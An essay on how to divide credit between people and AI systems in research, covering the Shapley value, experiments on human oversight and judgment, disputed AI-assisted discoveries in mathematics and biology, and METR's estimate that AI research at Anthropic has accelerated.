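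Submissions to Organization Science have risen by 42% since ChatGPT appeared, mainly because of AI-generated text. *Fighting Fire with Fire* points out that a journal with a fixed number of reviewers must accept longer delays or lower its standards. A journal that was using 80% of its reviewing capacity would need about 114% after the same rise. Rejecting papers without review relieves the reviewers but leaves editors with more to read. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a panel of statistics editors also described more submissions and overstretched reviewers, but couldn't establish that AI was the cause or agree on what had happened to quality.

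Reviewers are also using AI. Organization Science found some sign of AI use in more than 30% of its reviews, and Contaldi cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for a large machine-learning conference in late 2025.

To limit its load, arXiv may now suspend authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist (CERN Courier, 2026). Since October 1, 2026, it has also limited each person to two new papers a month. Contaldi saw no drop in submissions in the first three weeks, which makes sense if most of the growth comes from many people who each post one or two papers.

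Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* that private and social returns to AI diverge for several reasons besides the burden on reviewers. They find that the number of papers and the share of citations have risen with AI use, while novelty, disruption and breakthroughs show no comparable gains. The gap may arise partly because choices that make sense for individual researchers narrow the topics of the shared literature or fill it with errors. An audit of biomedical papers found one fabricated reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, compared with one for every 2,828 in 2023. AI may also harm doctoral training by taking over the writing, coding and analysis through which students learn to do research.

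Castellacci and colleagues also expect that checking AI output will create new work, so researchers may work more hours. That would lower productivity per hour even if the number of papers kept rising.

AI also makes it harder for universities and funders to judge researchers by their papers. They use past work to predict what a researcher can do next, which is difficult if they don't know how much of that work AI did. Researchers have little reason to disclose their use of AI, since readers rated manuscripts 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they knew that AI had helped.

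Disclosure of AI use in mathematics has risen quickly but still looks incomplete. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that the share of mathematics preprints disclosing substantive use of AI rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 14% in August. Contaldi's figures imply that about 40% of that August's mathematics papers were beyond what normal growth would have produced. If AI was behind most of these extra papers, most authors who relied on it did not disclose it.

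## Ways to divide credit between people and machines

Full disclosure of AI use would show who did what on a paper, but not how much of the result to credit to each. When a result depends on both people and AI systems, their contributions overlap, and reasonable rules can divide credit for the same work very differently.

### Why the contributions add up to too much

Suppose a person working alone produces research worth 2 units, an AI working alone produces 1, and together they produce 10. Removing the person would cut output from 10 to 1, a loss of 9, and removing the AI would cut it to 2, a loss of 8. These losses add up to 17, which is more than the 10 units there are to divide.

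Working together adds 7 units to the 3 that the person and the AI would produce separately. Those 7 units disappear if either one leaves, so the loss from removing the person and the loss from removing the AI both include them, and adding the two losses counts them twice. This happens whenever the contributors are complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive.

Substitutes have the opposite problem. Suppose the person could produce 8 alone, the AI could produce 7 alone, and together they produce 10. Removing the person would reduce output by 3 and removing the AI would reduce it by 2, so half of the output would be credited to neither.

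The economists Alchian and Demsetz argued in 1972 that finding out what each member of a team adds can be so expensive that employers measure effort instead. *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams* replies that this practical difficulty is different from true synergy, where separating what each input adds is impossible in principle, even with better records.

*Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) explains the two main answers from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups can share what they produce together. The first, the core, is the set of all divisions that no contributor or group of contributors could improve on by leaving. In our example, the person must get at least 2 units and the AI, or the company that owns it, at least 1. The core therefore includes any division that gives the person between 2 and 9 units, which is too wide a range to settle how to divide the credit.

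### The Shapley value

The second answer, the Shapley value, gives a single division of the credit. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953, and *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a simple way to calculate it. The contributors join one at a time, and each is credited with what they add on joining. Each contributor's share is the average of these credits over all the possible orders of joining.

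| Order of joining | Person adds | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Person first | 2 | 8 |
| AI first | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 |

With two contributors, the Shapley value gives each what they could produce alone plus half of what they gain by cooperating. The laboratory produced 14 units with AI, 12 without it and nothing without people, so cooperation added 2 units. The people are therefore credited with 13 units and the AI with 1.

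The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. It distributes all the value, gives nothing to a contributor who never adds anything, and gives equal credit to contributors who always add the same amount. Each contributor's credit for two results combined also equals the sum of its credit for each. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, consider this last condition harder to defend, because the value of one result may depend on another.

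Now suppose that the AI alone could produce 6 units instead of 1, while the joint result is still 10. The person adds 2 when joining first and 4 when joining second, so their credit falls from 5.5 to 3, although nothing in the joint work has changed. The lower figure makes sense as a measure of how much the project needed the person, but it is an odd measure of the quality of their work. If we recalculated it with each new AI model, researchers would keep losing credit for papers they had already finished.

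Doron-Arad and Mossel study whether credit should depend on unused ways of reaching the same result, and prove that under Shapley's four conditions it can't. So if the AI would have produced its 6 units by a different method, the person would keep a credit of 5.5. The person's credit falls to 3 only if the AI could have done 6 units of the actual work alone.

They also show that fair credit can encourage worse research. In their example, adapted here to AI, a researcher can choose between two proofs of the same theorem. The proof that uses the AI's idea is worth 1 unit but would earn the researcher no credit, while the proof that uses the researcher's own idea is worth 0.1 and would earn them all of the credit. Every rule that meets the fairness conditions rewards the researcher for choosing the worse proof. Sharing credit equally among everyone whose work could have contributed to the result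 by any route would remove this incentive, but it would also reward people whose work nobody used.

The Shapley value also depends on how we count contributors. If one person and nine AI agents produce a result that would be worth nothing without any one of them, each gets a tenth of the credit. If we count the nine agents as a single AI system, the person gets half. We also have to measure what each contributor would produce alone and what every possible group would produce together, which takes three measurements for two contributors and 1,023 for ten.

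### How six rules treat a brief decision

Most published figures use simpler rules. Suppose the person in our example works for ten hours at $100 an hour and writes 200 lines of code, while the AI runs for 40 hours, costs $250 and writes 1,800 lines. The person's share of the work is then 10% by lines, 20% by time and 80% by cost.

Suppose also that the person spent six of those minutes choosing the problem, and that work on any other problem would have been worthless. To see how much credit each rule gives this choice, we can treat it as a third contributor, separate from the rest of the person's work. After that choice, the person's other work produces 2 units alone, the AI produces 1 alone, and the two together produce 10, as before.

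| Rule | Question it answers | Credit for the six-minute choice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lines or words | Who produced the text? | 0% |
| Share of time | Who spent how long on the work? | 0.2% |
| Share of cost | Where did the money go? | 0.8% |
| Marginal contribution | What would be lost without this contributor? | 100% |
| Shapley value | What is a fair division of the whole result? | 38% |
| Growth accounting | How much growth came from using more of each input? | Six minutes of labor |

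The first three rules measure inputs and text, so they give almost no credit to a brief decision. The share of code that AI writes and the share of agents' output that goes into planning have the same weakness. Marginal contribution credits the choice with all 10 units of the result, but it also credits the person's other work with 9 and the AI with 8, so the credits add up to 27. The Shapley value gives 3.83 units to the choice, 3.33 to the person's other work and 2.83 to the AI.

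Growth accounting divides credit for a change in output rather than for a single result. Economists multiply the growth of each input by its share of total cost, and attribute the remaining output growth to productivity. Suppose people account for 80% of a laboratory's costs and AI for 20%. If hours worked rise by 5%, AI use by 50% and output by 30%, labor accounts for 4 percentage points of the growth and AI for 10. The other 16 could come from better models, better choices of problem or luck, which can't be separated with this method.

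Using cost shares in this way assumes that each input earns what its last unit adds to output. Shapley compared this kind of payment with the Shapley value, using the example of a landowner who does no work and laborers who own no land. If each of ten laborers adds one unit of crop, paying them what they add gives them the whole crop and the landowner nothing. The Shapley value gives the landowner half, because nobody can grow anything without the land. A laboratory's computing power is in a similar position, so the two methods could give it very different amounts of credit.

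AI developers face the same problem when they train several agents to work as a team. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes a system in which a planner directs worker agents. Each worker's credit is the team's score minus an estimate of the score without that worker. The planner's credit is the average of these differences, counting negative ones as zero, multiplied by a fixed weight. If the score would fall by 4 without one worker, fall by 2 without a second and rise by 1 without a third, the planner gets twice the weight. This bases the credit for a short plan on what the plan made possible, but somebody still has to choose the weight.

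### Two disputed shares in mathematics

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows how much the choice of rule for dividing credit can matter. In September 2026 its agents proved that a smooth flow, driven by a smooth external force, can break down in finite time. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked at once for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports a cost in the "millions of dollars". A rule that divided credit by time worked or text produced would give nearly all of it to the AI.

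But Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems with the help of several AI models. They had built on earlier research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from their work. OpenAI said it did not access the pair's user data for the proof, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the approaches appeared different.

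OpenAI says it began after hearing rumors that two famous problems had been solved. The rumors' marginal contribution depends on what OpenAI would have done without them, and counting agents or tokens can't settle that. If it would never have tried, the rumors contributed the whole proof, but if it would have tried a month later anyway, they only brought the proof forward by a month.

A decisive step can also come from the AI. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, runs to about 17 million lines of code. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge described guiding the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced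 me near the finish line". Either contribution might fit in a paragraph, so line counts would be a poor measure of them.

Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, argue against giving a percentage split, because the split depends on whether one measures time, text, proof steps or importance. They recommend describing what AI did at each stage of the research and identifying important pieces, such as a lemma that overcame the main obstacle, however short. They also distinguish the source of an argument from whoever checked it. If a person verified a lemma that AI supplied, the result may be more reliable, but the lemma still came from the AI.

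### Better measures of text

Some researchers have tried to improve on counting words. *NIRVANA* (2026), a study of students who wrote essays with ChatGPT, measures each student's share of all additions and deletions. Suppose a student pastes in 1,000 words from ChatGPT, deletes 300 of them and adds 100. The student wrote 12.5% of the final essay but made 29% of the additions and deletions. *NIRVANA* acknowledges that this measure still misses planning, thinking of ideas and deciding whether to keep the AI's text.

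*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) compares an AI's draft of a climate assessment with the experts' final version. It reports the share of the draft's content that survived and the share of the final content that was new. Reporting both avoids reducing credit to a single split, but an expert who carefully reads a good draft and approves it unchanged still appears to have added nothing.

Another method uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is, with and without the person's prompt:

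human contribution = 1 − (surprise with the prompt / surprise without it)

One measure of the person's contribution is the share of a text's surprise that the prompt removes. If the text has a surprise of 100 without the prompt and 40 with it, the person's contribution is 60%. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, inflated this measure by adding eight random codes to a prompt and asking the AI to copy them into a news article. The codes are nearly impossible to guess without the prompt and easy to predict with it, so they raise the person's score a lot despite adding nothing useful. For one model, the same articles averaged 85% human when scored with the full prompt and 15% when scored with the codes removed from the prompt.

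A transcript also can't show whether the person wrote the prompt or pasted it from another AI. Amin and colleagues prove that if a machine could have written the prompt, any method that uses only the transcript has a worst-case error of at least half the contribution in question.

### Past credit and future losses

Dividing credit for a finished result is different from predicting what would happen without people. In the original example, the AI's Shapley value is 4.5 units, but the AI alone would produce only 1. Shares of credit must add up to the whole result, a constraint that doesn't apply to predicted losses.

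Marginal contribution is closer to a forecast, but it covers only the immediate loss on one project. A laboratory that lost its researchers might recover some of the output by buying better AI systems. Its losses might also grow as mistakes accumulate and nobody chooses good new problems.

The difference between a person's share of the work and their effect on its value is especially clear in oversight. Suppose an AI makes 100 code changes a month, each worth 1 unit. In one month out of ten, one change is faulty and would cause damage worth 60 units, but a human reviewer catches it. That month's output is worth 99 units with the reviewer and 39 without. The AI wrote all of the code, so the reviewer's share of the lines is zero.

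Removing the reviewer would have changed nothing in the other nine months, so even the reviewer's marginal contribution to those months' results is zero. The reviewer still prevents an average loss of 6 units a month, and a laboratory deciding whether to keep human review should use that average. To estimate it, the laboratory needs to know how often the AI makes serious mistakes, what share of them people catch and how much damage they would do if missed.

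### Authorship and responsibility

Journals base authorship partly on responsibility, which can't be measured by someone's share of the work. In *Use of AI by Authors*, part of its recommendations, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) tells authors not to list AI tools as authors because the tools cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. Authors must disclose how they used AI, and journals may treat a failure to do so as misconduct. An AI could therefore write nearly all of a paper without becoming an author, while the people who submit it remain responsible for every error.

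Records of who contributed what don't settle who is responsible either. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out that AI can shape small decisions without users noticing, and that a record of its influence does not determine who is to blame if one of those decisions causes harm. Readers learn even less when only a company is named as the author. According to *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI's proof lists only "OpenAI" as its author, so readers can't tell which parts came from its researchers, its agents or earlier work.

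## Studies of what human judgment and oversight contribute

To measure how much worse a result would have been without people, researchers have to change the human role while keeping the rest of the work the same. A record of who did what isn't enough. At OpenAI, people stepped in during more than half of the longer tasks that agents completed, but nobody knows how many of those tasks would otherwise have failed.

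### Teams with more or less human control

In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams*, Brodeur and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce the results of published social science papers and looked for mistakes in them. Some teams worked without AI, some worked with it, and the rest gave an AI minimal guidance and let it do the checking.

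Teams without AI reproduced results about as often as AI-assisted teams, and their success rate was 57 percentage points higher than that of AI-led teams. They also found 0.7 more major errors per team than AI-assisted teams, which found 0.4 more than AI-led teams.

These differences estimate marginal contributions. On average, teams found 0.4 more major errors with full human involvement than when the AI led, and 0.7 fewer with the AI as an assistant than with no AI. On this measure, the people therefore contributed more to the joint work than the AI did, and they would have done better without it.

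The experiment used models from 2024, so its success rates are out of date. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) attributes many failures to choices that papers leave unstated, such as how to treat missing values or whom to exclude from the sample. Recent agents can try several options and compare the output with the published figures. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an AI must reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, Anthropic reports that success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. But noticing that an analysis is wrong is harder than rerunning it, and CORE-Bench doesn't test whether an AI can notice such errors.

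*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues that human oversight is what makes AI-assisted social science reliable. Its ablation experiment removes parts of the system to see what each one adds. The paper presents its findings on how the parts work together as exploratory because each condition had only 20 runs. If half the runs in a condition succeeded, the 95% interval for the success rate would be about 28% to 72%, so only a very large effect of oversight would be distinguishable from chance.

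### Who chooses the experiments

In AI research, a weak result can come from a poor idea or from poor code. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, separate these causes by holding constant who writes the code. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but they measure only experiment design and interpretation.

A person or an AI model, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Nobody tells the agent whether its instructions come from a person. The Researcher uses the report to design the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until the run has used 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours have passed.

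Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks on problems such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid the experts to read up on the field first, and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

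The main measure is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed to reach the same score. The best model, Opus 5.5, had a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that ratio, a model would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert all 40. The interval is wide because the ratios often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. The comparison favors the expert in one way, because it sets a model's average over several runs against the best of at least two people.

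On these tasks, a laboratory that replaced the expert with Opus 5.5 would lose nothing and would save money. A run cost $282 on average with the model and $9,123 with an expert, mostly because of the expert's pay. Computing time cost $2.50 an hour, so the model's better choice of experiments saved only about $57. For large experiments, the savings on computing would far exceed the pay of the person choosing them. If a research program spent $1 million on computing, a ratio of 2.3 would save about $565,000.

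However, the ratio measures how quickly a model matches the expert, not how much better its final result is. The ratio for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A separate measure of the final result's quality has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

The experts also kept some advantages. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

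Originality did not distinguish the experts' submissions from the models'. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by how far they departed from published methods, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either. Of those, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified a known component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent a method.

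### When nobody supplies the score

Every task in the main experiment had a fast and reliable score. Most research has no such score, so part of a researcher's job is to decide what would count as progress. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the scoring rule on four of the tasks, so the model had to build its own measure.

| Model | Ratio to expert, score visible | Ratio to expert, score hidden |
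|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Hiding the score cut both ratios by half or more, although with four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the score and would probably have done worse without it too, so the lower figures probably understate how well the models would compare with experts who couldn't see it. If hiding the score also halved Opus 5.5's advantage, the model would roughly equal an expert who could still see the score.

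Opus 5.0 often built its own tests from public datasets similar to what it predicted the hidden data would be. The older Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of its training data instead, and those scores often predicted the real ones poorly. This suggests that models are also learning to choose good measures.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems for *TasteVal* and wrote the scoring code themselves, spending an average of about 30 hours on each task. The comparison doesn't include that work. It also doesn't test teamwork, because the experts could not use AI to choose experiments. An expert and a model that each make good choices might make better ones together, or the expert might overrule the model when the model was right. *TasteVal* shows what happens when a model replaces a person, but measuring what a person adds to a model would require Brodeur's three-way design.

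METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) keeps people in charge and varies the model instead. METR gave participants eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model, and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

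Running time is an objective score, so padding the work would not have improved it. But the 1.8 measures how much a better model helps people who already use AI. It doesn't show how much either group's result depended on the people. A task with a less obvious goal might have left them more to do.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested judgment on real research instead of set tasks. It reviewed Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour that wasted effort before the session got back on track. Anthropic showed several Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the researcher or the model chose better.

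Suggestions from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Those from Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time.

The way Anthropic selected the moments explains much of this difference. A model whose choices were as good as the researchers' on average, but unrelated to them from one moment to the next, would win seven times in eight if tested only on the worst quarter of the researchers' choices, and once in eight if tested only on the best quarter. Neither win rate would mean that the model was better or worse than the researchers.

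Anthropic acknowledges that the first set does not compare people and models on equal terms, and uses it mainly to track progress between models. That use is sound because every model faced the same moments. To estimate who chooses better overall, we would need to know how common each kind of moment is. If one decision in ten were a detour and the rest were strong, a model that won 64% of the time on detours and 20% on strong decisions would beat the researcher about 24% of the time overall. Most real decisions probably fall between the two sets, where nobody has tested the models.

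Another difficulty is that the judge could see that the researcher's direction had failed, which makes almost any alternative look better, but nobody tested whether the model's suggestion would have failed too. A Claude judge might also favor suggestions that resemble its own. Anthropic added the second set to check for this, and the 20% result shows that the judge did not prefer Claude every time. The result is weaker evidence against hindsight bias, because knowing that a choice had worked would tilt the judge toward the researcher.

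A model with these win rates could still help a researcher a lot if either of them could tell when the researcher was on a detour. The researcher would take the model's advice during detours and ignore it otherwise. Someone who always followed the advice would avoid some detours but abandon many good directions. The researcher's contribution would lie largely in knowing when to follow the model's advice, which the test did not measure.

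### A project with people only at the start

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which AI agents made nearly all the decisions. The research question was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Anthropic scored methods on a scale where 0% is the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. A group of agents powered by Claude then proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another, and reached 97%.

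The agents worked 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing. If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as long. At $100 an hour, the researchers' time would have cost $8,000, so they recovered 2.9 percentage points per $1,000, compared with 5.4 for the agents. This rough comparison leaves out the researchers' computing costs and ignores diminishing returns, which would make the last points harder to gain than the first.

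People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic describes setting the direction as people's only meaningful contribution. To see how much credit that deserves, suppose this work took 40 hours at $100 an hour, that the agents would have achieved nothing without a problem and a way to score it, and that people without the agents would have recovered the same 23% as the two researchers.

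| Rule for dividing credit | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of experiments designed | 0% | 100% |
| Share of time | 5% | 95% |
| Share of cost | 18% | 82% |
| Loss if removed, as a share of the result | 100% | 76% |
| Shapley value | 62% | 38% |

Although the agents did all of the experimental work, the Shapley value gives most of the credit to the researchers, because they could have achieved something alone and the agents, by assumption, could not. If the researchers had worked alone for ten weeks instead of one and recovered half of the gap, the agents' share would fall from 38% to 24%. It would rise if agents could have found an equally good problem and written their own rubric.

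The table divides credit for the score, which doesn't measure how valuable the discovery is. Recovering 97% of the gap on small models may be a useful first step, but the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

### Judging work that has no score

If people contribute mainly by choosing problems and measures of success, we need to know how well AI could make those choices. In June, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 on an open-ended research task, and the model made poor choices about which metrics to focus on and which information to prioritize. It did much better on hard software tasks, including some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve.

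METR tested judgment more directly in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest evaluations of public models, which include tasks that a computer can't score automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks.

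In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and did not consider any of them useful. Designing tests is close to the work that people did in the weak-supervisor project, since a new test defines what will count as success. In the other task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a test of conceptual argument in September, when it evaluated Opus 5.5's possible effect on AI research (METR, 2026).

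The models have still improved at designing tests. METR placed models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Since its staff found none of the designs useful, that bar must be lower than the standard they would set for their own work. Counting plausible designs can therefore give the AI too much credit. If a researcher rejects ten of them and writes an eleventh, the count would give the AI ten-elevenths of the credit, even though the researcher contributed nearly everything of value.

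METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. They may fall short partly because developers train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and have no equally easy way to tell whether a research direction was wise. METR (2026) likewise judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

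Human judgment is an inconsistent standard for judging models. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE by asking experienced AI safety researchers which of two research proposals was better. At first the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Anthropic then had them discuss their scores and kept only the comparisons they were confident about. It estimates that another researcher would agree with the final answers 77% of the time.

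Fable 5 agreed with those answers 60% of the time when it reasoned at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so the interval around the 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, and the model may be little better than chance or nearly as good as a person. Jaffe and Sherburn add that TASTE compares models with experts' preferences instead of with how the research turned out. If experts share a mistaken idea of what makes a good proposal, a model with better judgment would score worse.

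The low initial agreement is also a reason to be cautious about how much credit people get for choosing problems. The choice can matter a great deal, as in the weak-supervisor project. But if two experts often pick different proposals from the same pair, many of those choices depend more on luck than on skill, and a laboratory might do as well by having agents try both.

### Rating autonomy in mathematics

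Some of these questions are easier to answer in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof no matter who or what wrote it. People then contribute little by checking each step, but it remains uncertain who had the ideas and whether the theorem matters.

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), a group led by researchers at Google DeepMind, propose rating mathematical results separately for autonomy and significance. The autonomy scale runs from work done mainly by people, through collaboration, to work done essentially by AI alone. The significance scale runs from negligible novelty to landmark breakthroughs. Separate ratings keep a trivial theorem from seeming impressive just because no person was involved.

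They also propose that a result come with a "human-AI interaction card" that records the important exchanges between the mathematicians and the AI. Readers could see whether a prompt only stated the problem or also suggested how to solve it. The card would be a good place for the stage-by-stage account that Tian and Narayanan recommend instead of a percentage.

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably be rated a collaboration at the highest level of significance. But "collaboration" also covers a project in which the AI only tidied up the references, so a card recording Alpöge's steering and Claude's late suggestion would be more informative than the rating.

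OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is harder to classify. The agents' work may look almost entirely autonomous if we start from the moment OpenAI gave them the problem. But the dispute was over OpenAI's earlier decision to try the problem after hearing rumors of other people's progress, and a card that began with the first prompt would omit that decision.

A card for a single theorem also leaves out failures. Feng and colleagues describe an AI system that attempted 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved four of them autonomously. Human experts had to examine the promising answers to decide which were correct and new, so finding the four solutions took a good deal of human work, even though each can fairly be called autonomous. An account of the whole project's productivity would have to include the hours spent on answers that turned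 out to be wrong or already known.

The people who fill in a card may also have a stake in the rating. A company that sells AI models benefits if a result looks autonomous, while a mathematician seeking a job benefits if it doesn't. Publishing the full transcript would let others check the rating, but a transcript of thousands of agents working at once could be too long for anyone to read.

### The CRISPR-like discovery

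In one biology dispute, people disagree about the human role in a discovery and have no shared record of what the humans did. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that scientists adapted into a tool for editing genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

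Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If so, the Copenhagen team's conversations could not have reached the agents through training or through the biology team. That answers a charge of copying but leaves Mestre's own explanation open, because biologists who know a field well can point a search toward a promising family of enzymes without having seen anyone else's unpublished results.

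How much credit the people at Anthropic deserve depends on what they told the agents. If they asked only for anything unusual in the databases, the agents deserve most of the credit for the discovery. If they named the kind of enzyme to look for and the features that would make it interesting, they greatly narrowed the search, perhaps in a few sentences. The number of agents doesn't show which case applies, since 950 agents could have run for 21 hours in either. Researchers could find out by reading the instructions and running a second search with agents that receive only the broad request.

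The value of the discovery also depends on whether the Copenhagen team would soon have published the same finding. If so, Anthropic's search mainly made it public earlier, regardless of whether people or AI guided the agents. The search may still have been remarkably quick, and the finding is more credible because two groups reached it independently. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does, so it was too soon to say how much credit there was to divide.

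## Estimates for a whole AI company

An AI company's research produces a series of models that can be compared on the same tests. If the models begin to improve faster, the research has probably sped up, although the reason may be extra staff or computing power rather than AI. This approach covers the whole company and doesn't depend on counting code or papers.

The main example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup.

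### How a capability index works

A capability index is a single score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. One benchmark can't track years of progress, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. Epoch AI's index links easy and hard benchmarks by assuming that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

share correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

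C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and an a of 0.2. A model at 130 gets 12% right, one at 150 gets 88%, and one at 160 gets 98%. A model at 170 gets 99.8%, so the benchmark is saturated at that level and comparing the best models requires harder benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the models' scores.

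Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. Acceleration on the AECI is the rate at which scores rise in a recent period divided by the rate in an earlier period.

### METR's findings

METR's team worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team saw the unreleased models' scores but didn't try the models. The team could place these models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access.

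| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the AECI | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other ways of analyzing the AECI | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment, October 2026 | about 2x |

The overall judgment compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and draws partly on evidence that METR could not publish. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3x or 3x, and Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous. The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or the shape of the scale.

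Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) With public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview in April and otherwise kept to its old pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the jump might be temporary, because Mythos Preview appeared to belong to a new tier of larger models. Strong scores from later models make a lasting change more likely.

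The 1.4x figure is harder to explain away. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two readings of it, that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the first reading is right, part of the apparent acceleration is Anthropic catching up after a slow start.

### Separating AI from other causes

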